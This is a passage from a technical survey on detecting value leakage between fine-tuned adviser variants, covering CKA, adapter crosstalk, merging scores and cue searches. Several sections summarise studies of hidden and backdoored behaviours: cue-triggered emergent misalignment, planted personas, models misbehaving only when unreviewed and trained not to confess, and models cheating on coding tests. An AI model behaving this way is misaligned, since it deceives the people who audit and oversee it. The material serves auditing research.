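F and T normally share the base model's coordinates, so the developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring the distance between their activations on each prompt and listing the prompts where it is largest. In the first example, the ten family prompts would stand out. In the second, the distance would be large on every prompt, so the developer would still have to read the replies.

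In real models too, similar activations need not mean similar answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. The pattern reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

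They also found that CKA was higher on problems where two models' answers differed (0.951) than on problems where the answers matched (0.906). The two groups of problems varied in size, and CKA tends to be higher with fewer prompts, so group size may explain part of this difference. Even so, the comparison does not support using high CKA as evidence of agreement.

The similarity between models depends heavily on the layer compared. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. A developer who compares F and T only in early layers may mainly learn that both were given the same question.

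Architecture alone can also produce a high score. Models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. All of these comparisons are between different base models. F and T start from the same weights, so their CKA will probably be high regardless of their values. The CKA between F and a second copy of F trained from another random start is therefore a better baseline than zero.

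Deliberately making representations less alike has had mixed results. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used CKA to encourage differences between the members of an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. In image classification, this improved substantially on random ensembles when a simple classifier used the models' features. In language modelling, none of the many versions Yunis tried outperformed random ensembles. Combining models helps only if their predictions differ, and the more diverse activations may not have made the predictions more diverse, or may have changed them in ways that were no more useful.

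### Whether a difference affects the answer

A more direct test is to use one model's activations inside another. *Model stitching* joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of a second through a small trained conversion, and measures how well the combined network performs. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, explain that stitching can succeed even when two image classifiers rely on different visual cues. They therefore train the conversion on artificial images that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones. If the second network relies on details that the first ignores, these images expose the difference. The method revealed disagreements between classifiers that ordinary stitching had missed.

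The developer can run F and T on the bakery question, replace T's activations at one layer with F's, usually without converting them, and let T finish the reply. If T then gives F's advice, the difference between their activations at that layer affects the advice. Even a large difference may be irrelevant if T's advice stays the same.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer they measured how much its attention patterns had changed. They then estimated which connections inside the model mattered for the task, using pairs of prompts in which the second, $x'$, lacked the key information in the first, $x$. The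 importance of a connection is approximately

$$S = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a L(x)\cdot(a(x)-a(x'))\big]\right|,$$

where $a$ is the activation that the connection carries and $L$ is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival. The product estimates how much of that lead would disappear if the connection carried the activation from the incomplete prompt.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. To check the estimate, the researchers replaced the activations on the highest-ranked connections, which harmed performance much more than doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen connections. A developer could use the method on T by removing the mention of the family's four generations in the trade from the bakery question, then finding the connections that affect T's choice between the bakery and the job abroad.

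### Crosstalk when two adapters are active

Comparing weights matters most when a developer wants to combine configurations, for example to make an adviser that respects both freedom and tradition. Write F's adapter as $\Delta_F = B_F A_F$ and T's as $\Delta_T = B_T A_T$. If both are active at full strength on the same layer, an input $h$ produces

$$Wh + \Delta_F h + \Delta_T h.$$

With F alone, the output would be $Wh + \Delta_F h$. The extra term, $\Delta_T h$, is the *crosstalk* that F receives from T. It can strengthen F's effect, weaken it or add something unrelated, depending on its direction. The squared size of the combined change is

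$$\lVert \Delta_F h + \Delta_T h\rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta_F h\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_T h\rVert^2 + 2\,(\Delta_F h)\cdot(\Delta_T h).$$

The last term is positive when the adapters push the same way and negative when they oppose each other. Averaged over many inputs, the dot product is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_F h)\cdot(\Delta_T h)\big] = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta_F^{\top}\Delta_T\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}],$$

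where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which activations tend to occur together, so crosstalk depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

For example, suppose F's adapter multiplies the first activation by (1, 0), and T's multiplies the second by (0.6, 0.8). The weight matrices have a cosine of zero because they have no non-zero entry in the same place. But the bakery question involves both freedom and tradition, so it might give $h = (1, 1)$. F then adds (1, 0) and T adds (0.6, 0.8), and these vectors have a cosine of 0.6. If T added (−0.6, 0.8) instead, applying both adapters would add only 0.4 along F's direction, whereas F alone adds 1.

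Crosstalk can also come from earlier layers. If T's adapter has already changed $h$ by $\delta$, F's adapter acts on $h + \delta$ and adds an unintended $\Delta_F\delta$. A score that compares the two adapters one layer at a time misses this effect.

Some merging methods add yet another kind of interference, because they combine the thin matrices $A$ and $B$ separately. For two adapters,

$$\tfrac12(B_F+B_T)(A_F+A_T) = \tfrac12(\Delta_F+\Delta_T) + \tfrac12(B_FA_T+B_TA_F).$$

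The last bracket combines the inputs that one adviser's adapter responds to with the outputs that the other's produces, so it belongs to neither adviser. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such terms using adapters they had trained on single Wikipedia articles. On questions asked with the article in the prompt, including these terms in a merge lowered the score by at most 0.035 of the separate adapters' score, and usually did not lower it at all.

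A scaling error did far more damage. The researchers had divided both thin matrices by the number of adapters $N$, which reduced each adapter's contribution to $1/N^2$ of its strength instead of $1/N$. With 32 articles from different subjects, the merged adapter kept only 0.62 of the separate adapters' score, and the loss had grown steadily with $N$, as it might if the adapters were interfering with each other. With the correct scaling, the merged adapter kept 0.95. A developer who sees F weaken after merging should check F's scaling before attributing the loss to interference from T.

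### Scores for weight overlap

The simplest overlap score is the cosine between the two weight changes. Another compares the sets of directions in which the adapters can change a layer's output. If the columns of $U_F$ and $U_T$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span these directions for two adapters of rank $r$, then

$$\cos(\Delta_F,\Delta_T) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Delta_F^{\top}\Delta_T)}{\lVert\Delta_F\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_T\rVert}, \qquad o(F,T) = \frac{\lVert U_F^{\top}U_T\rVert}{\sqrt r}.$$

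The cosine leaves out $\Sigma$, which amounts to assuming that all activations vary equally and independently. The *subspace overlap* $o$ is 1 if the adapters share all their output directions and 0 if they share none, but it doesn't distinguish an update from its opposite. If $\Delta_T$ were $-\Delta_F$, the overlap would be 1 even though loading both adapters would cancel F completely.

A cosine near zero between F and T is no evidence that they have learned different things. Pulici and colleagues calculated that two adapters could receive identical training signals and still have a cosine of only about $r/d$, where $r$ is the adapters' rank and $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer. The calculation assumes that the random initial values in LoRA's $A$ matrix change little during training. For rank 8 and 4,096 inputs, the expected cosine is 0.002. For two rank-64 adapters both trained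 to be F, it would be 0.016.

Subspace overlap has a chance level of about $\sqrt{r/d}$, where $r$ is the rank and $d$ is now the number of outputs. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, this is 0.044 at rank 8 and 0.125 at rank 64. The average overlap among the 150 article adapters was 0.155, about three times the chance level for their mix of layers. As with CKA, the scores for two separately trained copies of F serve as a reference for a high value.

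### Disentanglement error

Research on *task arithmetic*, the adding and subtracting of weight changes, offers a score based on behaviour instead. In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard defined a *disentanglement error* that measures how often adding a second weight change alters the answers on the first one's inputs, and the reverse. For F and T at full strength, with $f_F$ and $f_T$ the choices of the separate advisers and $f_{FT}$ those of the merged model,

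$$\xi = P_{x\sim D_F}\big[f_{FT}(x)\neq f_F(x)\big] + P_{x\sim D_T}\big[f_{FT}(x)\neq f_T(x)\big].$$

If adding T changes 12 of F's 100 choices on the freedom questions, and adding F changes 8 of T's 100 choices on the tradition questions, the error is 0.20.

The measure suits tasks with separate inputs, such as recognising cars and reading handwritten digits, because one model can do both perfectly. The advisers may answer the same questions. Whenever F and T disagree, the merged model has to differ from at least one of them, so on a shared set of questions

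$$\xi \ge P\big[f_F(x)\neq f_T(x)\big].$$

If F recommends the job abroad and T recommends the bakery, and they disagree like this on 60 per cent of the questions, $\xi$ is at least 0.60 even with perfect merging. The developer should report this minimum beside the error and judge the merged adviser against its own specification, which must define what the adviser should do when freedom and tradition conflict.

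### Adapters loaded one at a time

If the developer loads only F's adapter, the term $\Delta_T h$ is absent, so T causes no crosstalk, however much the weights overlap. F's outputs can still reflect T's values if both variants learned the same behavior from shared training data.

The article adapters are a good example of such shared learning. Pulici and colleagues compared each article's own adapter with adapters for other articles on two tests. In the *open-book* test, the model answered questions with the article in the prompt. In the *cloze* test, it filled in a blank in a sentence about the article, without the article in the prompt. A random other article's adapter achieved 82 per cent of the own adapter's gain over the base model in the open-book test, but only 2 per cent (interval −19 to 17 per cent) in the cloze test.

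All the adapters had apparently learned to extract answers from a supplied text, and perhaps to handle their shared prompt format. Each adapter still showed this behaviour when loaded alone.

Misrouting can look like leakage too. In the leakage matrix, F's replies sided with tradition on 15 per cent of the tradition items and T's on 80 per cent. If the server sends 5 per cent of F's conversations to T, the rate in F's conversations rises to $0.95 \times 15 + 0.05 \times 80$, or about 18 per cent. A slight traditional leaning in every reply could produce the same average. The developer can distinguish the two causes by recording which adapter was active for each reply. If the cause is misrouting, the developer needs to repair the server, because retraining F would not help.

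### Whether the scores predict merging

The strongest evidence in favour of such scores comes from image classifiers. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision model separately on each of 20 tasks and merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models with five methods. They calculated 28 measures for each pair before merging, then fitted a weighted sum of these to predict how much of the separate models' accuracy the merged model would keep. They tested the prediction on pairs that included a task left out of the fit, and repeated the experiment with a second version of the vision model.

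The correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.54 for one version and 0.65 for the other. Five measures had coefficients with the same sign for every method and both versions. A positive coefficient in the table means a higher value of the measure went with better merging.

| Measure for a pair of models | Average coefficient (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Distance between gradients for the image encoder | −23.5 |
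| Distance between weight changes | −8.1 |
| Overlap of the main input directions | +8.2 |
| Cosine between gradients for the image encoder | +2.0 |
| Cosine between gradients for the input image | +1.0 |

A gradient shows how a model's error would respond to small changes, here to the encoder's weights or the image. The researchers estimated the gradients from ten examples per task. Leaving out all the gradient measures reduced the average correlation by 0.15 and 0.13. Leaving out the group that included weight distance reduced it by only about 0.01, so weight distance added little beyond the other measures.

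Pulici and colleagues merged 200 pairs of article adapters and found no relationship between weight distance and the change in accuracy (rank correlation 0.000). The distance between the articles' meanings did not predict the change either. Pairs from the same subject lost 2.6 points and pairs from different subjects lost 0.5, so similar pairs, if anything, merged worse.

The weights contained information about the articles. On average, 71 per cent of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same subject, compared with 16 per cent by chance. But in a separate test with 30 articles, the nearest other adapter was no better than a random one at recalling an article's facts, though the test was too small to rule out a considerable advantage.

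The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues got most of their predictive power from gradients, which the merged-pair test on articles did not include. The article adapters also varied little in overlap, with every cosine between 0.004 and 0.013, and merging changed accuracy by less than two points on average. With only four held-out questions per article, a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. It remains unclear whether weight distance would be a better predictor for adapters that interfere strongly.

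Overlap also doesn't always have the same effect. In the image study, pairs with more overlap between their main input directions merged better. Li and colleagues found the reverse when they fine-tuned a model on one language task and tested it on another. Performance on the second task fell more when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during training reduced the drop, so they were at least partly responsible. Shared components may help when two tasks need them to do similar things and hurt when the tasks need different things. F and T could well depend on the same components for the bakery question but need opposite results from them.

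Removing the overlap does not solve the problem either. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of image-generation adapters, each trained on one object or character. Their method randomly assigns each output coordinate of a layer to at most one adapter, so the two adapters' contributions are always at right angles. As a control, they used random masks that could overlap.

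Five people compared the images and decided each case by majority vote. They preferred the strictly separated version to the control in 52.7 per cent of cases, close to an even split. They preferred plain addition to strict separation in 81.3 per cent, probably because either kind of masking made the images worse. Content similarity, measured automatically, was about the same for all three methods.

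One reason may be that the next layer mixes the coordinates again. Suppose F adds (1, 0) and T adds (0, 1), which are at right angles. If the next layer subtracts the second number from the first, F contributes 1 and T contributes −1, so they cancel. Corrected steering vectors have the same limitation.

### An experiment for values

All of these merging studies measured task performance or image content, but a merged adviser could still write sensible, well-organised advice after losing the values that distinguished F from T. Something similar happened when Pulici and colleagues merged adapters for 16 or more articles. The merged adapters kept 87 to 89 per cent of the gain in the open-book test but only 12 to 16 per cent of the gain in the cloze test, and the data were also consistent with their keeping none of the cloze gain. A single adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94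 per cent of the cloze gain.

To test whether the scores work for values, a researcher could train 20 value configurations as adapters on one base model, with the same teacher, format and amount of training. The set should include neighbours on Schwartz's circle, opposites, and a few configurations trained twice. Before looking at any replies, the researcher would calculate the update cosine, the subspace overlap, the crosstalk weighted by $\Sigma$, the gradient distance and CKA for all 190 pairs.

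The next step would be to merge each pair at a fixed scale and test it on 200 held-out multiple-choice items for each of its two configurations, which takes 76,000 answers. The outcome is how much each value score differs from the score of the adapter alone. Merging each adapter with a neutral one of the same size would show how much of the change comes from adding any second adapter. Testing the 20 single adapters on all 20 sets of items takes another 80,000 answers and would show whether the same scores predict leakage without merging.

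The researcher would then predict the results for each configuration from pairs that do not include it, as Zhou and colleagues did for tasks. The 190 pairs are not independent because they come from only 20 adapters, so a significance test should shuffle the configurations' labels. The predictions must also be more accurate than a simple baseline, the distance between the two configurations on Schwartz's circle. If they are not, the developer can get the same information from the written specifications without examining the model's representations or weights.

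## Trying to draw out another configuration's values

The scores in a leakage matrix come from ordinary questions, so they can miss a configuration that appears only when a message contains a certain cue. Suppose F argues from tradition only in conversations that mention a pilgrimage, and one conversation in 5,000 does. A set of 400 ordinary questions then has about an 8 per cent chance of including one that mentions a pilgrimage. The developer has to search for cues deliberately to find the problem.

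Dubiński and colleagues suggest how such cues arise. Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves everywhere, or only in contexts that share some feature with the training examples, such as their format. If the developer later corrects the general change, the change in those contexts may remain.

### Three treatments that hid a behaviour

Their experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also endorse extreme views and give dangerous advice. To treat this, developers have proposed mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, or using inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt that makes the bad examples seem expected. Kwon and colleagues used inoculation prompting.

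Dubiński and colleagues asked the treated models eight open-ended questions, with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For most models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction in the system prompt to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Plain questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
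| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

Training on harmless chats afterwards worked best. The remaining 0.41 per cent is about ten answers in 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. The last row shows a method related to inoculation prompting. The users in its training data explained that they needed insecure code for a legitimate purpose, and the cue was a similar explanation.

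With inoculation prompting itself, the cues were harder to predict. GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under a system prompt that described it as malicious. Later, harmless system prompts, including requests to be truthful, also brought out misaligned answers. The same harmless prompts did not do this in the original model or in one trained to write secure code.

Another experiment involved a whole persona, which is closer to a value configuration. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 distinctively formatted answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked for the model's name in that format, it identified itself as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate in those nine to nearly 100 per cent. Prompts with the opposite meaning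 also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original. With one such prompt, the rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent between training runs, so a developer who tests a single trained copy of F may get an unrepresentative result.

Some ways of training reduced the problem. In experiments with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6 per cent of the time when another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including reasoning traces, the text in which a model works toward its answer, also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1 per cent of the time when trained on examples with traces, and 6.3 per cent when trained on the same examples without them. The rate was 18.4 per cent in a separate run, but the larger drop from that figure can't be attributed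 to the traces alone.

### Cues that training never included

A developer might try to avoid accidental cues by tying the unwanted behaviour to an invented word, which starts with no related words. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents in which AI systems behave badly only in a special mode, named by a new token. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

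The model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but had never seen the documents. O'Brien and colleagues then tried three system prompts that omitted the token but included an ordinary word for a confined or artificial setting. The rate rose to 0.38 with "sandbox", 0.43 with "simulation" and 0.51 with "quarantine", the last enough to cancel the documents' whole benefit. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate was 0.00 with every prompt, so the cues alone did not cause risky advice.

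*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* seems to show a firmer boundary. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to adopt an evil, flattering or fabricating persona whenever a trigger phrase preceded the user's message. The intended trait rose sharply when the trigger was present, and the models expressed these traits at close to their original level when it was absent. But Su and colleagues compared only the presence and absence of the trigger, so their results don't show whether similar phrases would also draw out the persona. The models in *Conditional misalignment* also showed little misalignment without a cue, but became misaligned when prompts contained cues that resembled the training context.

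The training data may still have made the boundary firmer. Su and colleagues used 500 examples with the trigger and 500 without it, and paired the same questions with bad and good replies, so only the trigger reliably indicated which kind of reply to give. If F and T share one set of weights and differ by a tag, the developer could similarly train both on the same questions. The experiment with poisoned fish recipes suggests that otherwise the subject of a question can become a cue. Its good and bad examples differed in subject, and related subjects became cues too.

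### Which contexts share behaviour

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why some behaviours stay in their training context and others spread. It proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences its replies in every context, and local personas that appear under particular prompts. Training in a context close to the default changes what all contexts share, so the behaviour spreads, while training in a distant context mostly changes the local persona.

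They measure how narrowly a behaviour stays in its training context. If $B(s)$ is the rate of the behaviour under system prompt $s$, $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the prompt used in training and $O$ is a set of other prompts that don't request the behaviour, then

$$\text{narrowness} = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{s \in O} B(s).$$

Suppose the three advisers share weights, and the model sides with tradition 80 per cent of the time under T's tag, 45 per cent under F's and 35 per cent under C's. The average under F's and C's tags is 40 per cent, so the narrowness of T's behaviour is 80 − 40, or 40 points.

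To predict narrowness, Zhao and colleagues ran each base model on 10,000 web texts under each training prompt before fine-tuning. They averaged the activations at the last token and calculated the cosine distance from the average under the model's default prompt. They then fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, 15 training prompts and four behaviours, including flattering the user and mentioning goblins. Distance correlated positively with narrowness, with an average correlation of 0.72 on Qwen3-4B and 0.59 on Llama-3.1-8B.

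They also deliberately brought one context closer to the default by training a model, under the prompt for a playful mentor, to reproduce its own default replies to web texts. When they then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt, it cheated about as often under other prompts, with a narrowness of −0.1 points instead of 18.5. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour that they tried.

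If this account holds for values, T's respect for tradition will spread more when the developer trains T under a generic prompt about being a helpful adviser than under a distinctive one. The distance is less useful for finding individual cues. Zhao and colleagues present it as a guide to relative narrowness and tested only fixed system prompts. An average over many prompts can also hide one that brings out the behaviour strongly. The developer can instead choose which cues to try by similarity of activations, which predicted the return of suppressed behaviours better than similarity of wording did.

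### A search with a fixed budget

Someone who keeps trying messages will eventually find one that works, so the developer should set a query budget before starting. Some queries are near copies of T's training context. The rest are messages on the same subjects, messages that share only a few words with that context or reverse its meaning, and unrelated messages. F's tag or adapter stays active throughout. T's exact tag doesn't count as a cue, since it is supposed to activate T.

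The developer also has to define success. F sided with tradition on 15 per cent of the tradition items in the leakage matrix, so 100 messages would almost certainly produce at least one traditional reply even if none of them worked as a cue. A better rule counts a message as successful only if F then sides with tradition on at least eight of ten held-out questions. At F's normal rate, a message would pass by luck about once in 100,000 attempts, if the ten answers are independent. Each attempt requires ten replies. To keep the scoring blind, the judge sees each question and reply, but not the cue or the name of the variant.

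If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 300 attempts. Finding nothing in 100 independent attempts is weak reassurance, because the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent.

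As with test items, rewordings of one idea are not independent. Suppose the 100 messages are ten ideas in ten wordings each, and an idea either works in every wording or in none. If 1 per cent of ideas work, the chance of finding one that works is only about 10 per cent. The developer should report the number of separate ideas as well as the number of messages.

If a language model runs the search, the materials it receives can change the result considerably. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios for a target model and a judge scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score for cheating on coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's work on a related benchmark. A summary of the benchmark without the records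 produced most of the increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The effects on flattery and harmful compliance were inconsistent. The developer should therefore give the auditor the same instructions, materials and budget for every variant.

### What any model will do on request

Even if a search succeeds many times, it may show only that F follows instructions. If a user asks F to play a devout grandfather, F will probably argue from tradition, and so would a model that had never been trained on T. Requests can have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests by default but accepted 76.1 per cent when a system prompt told it to.

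Leakage is therefore the amount by which F's score exceeds that of a matched control. The control has the same base model, F's training material and the same total amount of training, but neutral material replaces T's. It receives the same messages, and the same judge scores its replies. If the advisers differ only in their system prompts, F has had no training on T's material, so F in a fresh conversation is the control. Any excess must then come from something left over from T, such as text in the conversation memory.

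Suppose one message in 100 makes F answer like T, and one in 500 makes the control do so. The table gives the percentage chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts.

| Messages tried | F | Matched control | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 18.1 | 45.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 | 86.5 | 13.5 |

The excess shrinks at 1,000 messages because such a long search usually succeeds on the control too. Depending on the message budget, a single figure could make F look nearly clean or badly contaminated, so the developer should publish the success rate at several budgets, along with the rate per message.

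Finding no excess doesn't prove that F is clean. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the replies. One flattered users' faulty reasoning, for example, and another left out warnings about risks. Five control models always behaved well. Ten known prompting attacks drew out the bad behaviours from both groups at indistinguishable rates. An auditor who compared those rates might wrongly have cleared all five misbehaving models, and one who had no controls could have mistaken the successful attacks for evidence of hidden behaviour.

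### Tools that fail in an agent's hands

Unlike the developer of F, T and C, an outside auditor may not know which values to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to test how well automated auditors perform in that situation. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble values, such as strong concern for animal welfare or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model in one of two ways not to confess to it.

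An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write many varied openings and had the target continue each one as plain text.

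When the agent had to write its own openings for plain-text continuation, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. A tool can produce good evidence in a separate test and still not help an agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Agents also followed false leads or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For instance, one tool's summaries plainly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery. Tools that read the model's activations helped on some targets but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

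One of the 14 behaviours depended on who was asking. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this. Another tool made the model write messages from the user's side, and these invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. As a result, it exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions with the weaker training against confession. The same approach might reveal a cue for F that nobody had thought to try.

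Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which was trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Advisers trained on example replies learned their values in a way more like the second group, though they have no training in concealment. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

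### Fine-tuning as a test

Kane and colleagues' own method avoids the search for cues. They fine-tune a model briefly on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of the weights change, typically 3 to 25 per cent of an adapter. A model that already has the behaviour in some context should need less change to show it everywhere. They compare the resulting behaviour score $e_p$, with a share $p$ of the weights free to change, with the score $e_1$ after training all of them:

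$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

The method separated all five misbehaving models from their controls, though one of them, trained to leave tasks unfinished, required a larger share of the weights. It also separated seven models from the AuditBench suite from ordinary Qwen3-14B, using examples that were related but not identical to the hidden behaviours. The researchers had selected these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was known to sometimes claim that it had run code when it had not, a behaviour that nobody had planted. With 5 per cent of the weights free, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to bring out.

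A developer could train copies of F and the matched control on T's replies in this way. If F learned to argue from tradition faster than the control, that would suggest some of T's values were already present in F. The control must include F's own training, because a model taught to put freedom first may learn tradition more slowly than the base model. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal the cue, so the developer still wouldn't know which users were affected.

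### Training a variant to ignore cues

*Consistency training* is a direct remedy for cue sensitivity. The developer records F's replies to plain questions, adds cues to the same questions, and trains F to give the original replies. This differs from further training on harmless chats, which contain no cues. But the developer has to supply the cues, so one the developer didn't anticipate may still change F's replies. If F's plain replies already lean toward tradition, consistency training will preserve that leaning.

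Zhao and colleagues tested a related method, *persona-preserving regularisation*. While training a behaviour under one system prompt, they penalised any change in the model's replies under its default prompt. This resembles anchoring an update to the old model, but the penalty applies to a context instead of a region of questions. When they taught Qwen3-4B to cheat on coding tests, the penalty reduced cheating under other prompts from 69.5 to 10.7 per cent, while cheating under the training prompt rose from 69.0 to 74.2 per cent.

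This is close to what the developer wants for advisers that share weights, because T would keep its values and F would show fewer of them. But the method also makes behaviour depend more on its cue. When Zhao and colleagues used it on models with deliberately planted triggers, misbehaviour became less common without the trigger but stayed about as common with it. A developer who uses the method on T should therefore repeat the search with near copies of T's tag, because F's replies to ordinary questions will now be weaker evidence of what those cues can bring out.

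## Checking that a leakage metric is not a capability score

Scores from choices, free text, activations, weights and searches for cues can all change with the model's capability, even if its values stay the same.

A stronger base model may follow every configuration better, so if the developer moves F, T and C to a larger model and leakage falls, the method of keeping the advisers apart may not be the cause. Within one base model, an overly strong steering vector or poor training data can damage a variant so that it cannot answer properly, and its failures may resemble another adviser's values.

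Suppose each of C's test items offers two options. In the leakage matrix, C chose the traditional option on 35 per cent of the tradition items, and the base model did so on 30 per cent. If damage makes C pick at random on 40 per cent of the items, its score becomes 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 50 = 41 per cent. Its gap over the base model more than doubles, from 5 to 11 percentage points, although C hasn't become any more traditional. Random picking moves every score toward 50 per cent, so damage looks like leakage where the base model scores below 50 per cent and can hide leakage where it scores above.

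### Correlating safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a check for differences between base models. Their title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

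$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j.$$

This one number captured 70.8 per cent of the variance across the 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
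|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench (replies that people prefer) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions (avoiding bias when the text gives the answer) | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (avoiding bias when it does not) | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy (not repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS behaves like another capability benchmark. Training compute alone predicted the ETHICS scores about equally well.

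Ren, Basart and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they advise measuring the correlation instead of inferring it from the type of test. The difference between knowledge and behaviour matters for the advisers' test items. A question about what a traditional parent would think tests knowledge of tradition, which stronger models probably have more of, while a question about what the woman should do tests which value the model favours.

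The negative figure for sycophancy means the more capable models flattered users more. For a leakage metric, a strong negative correlation is as much a warning as a strong positive one, because capability predicts the score either way. A correlation near zero does not show that a metric is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

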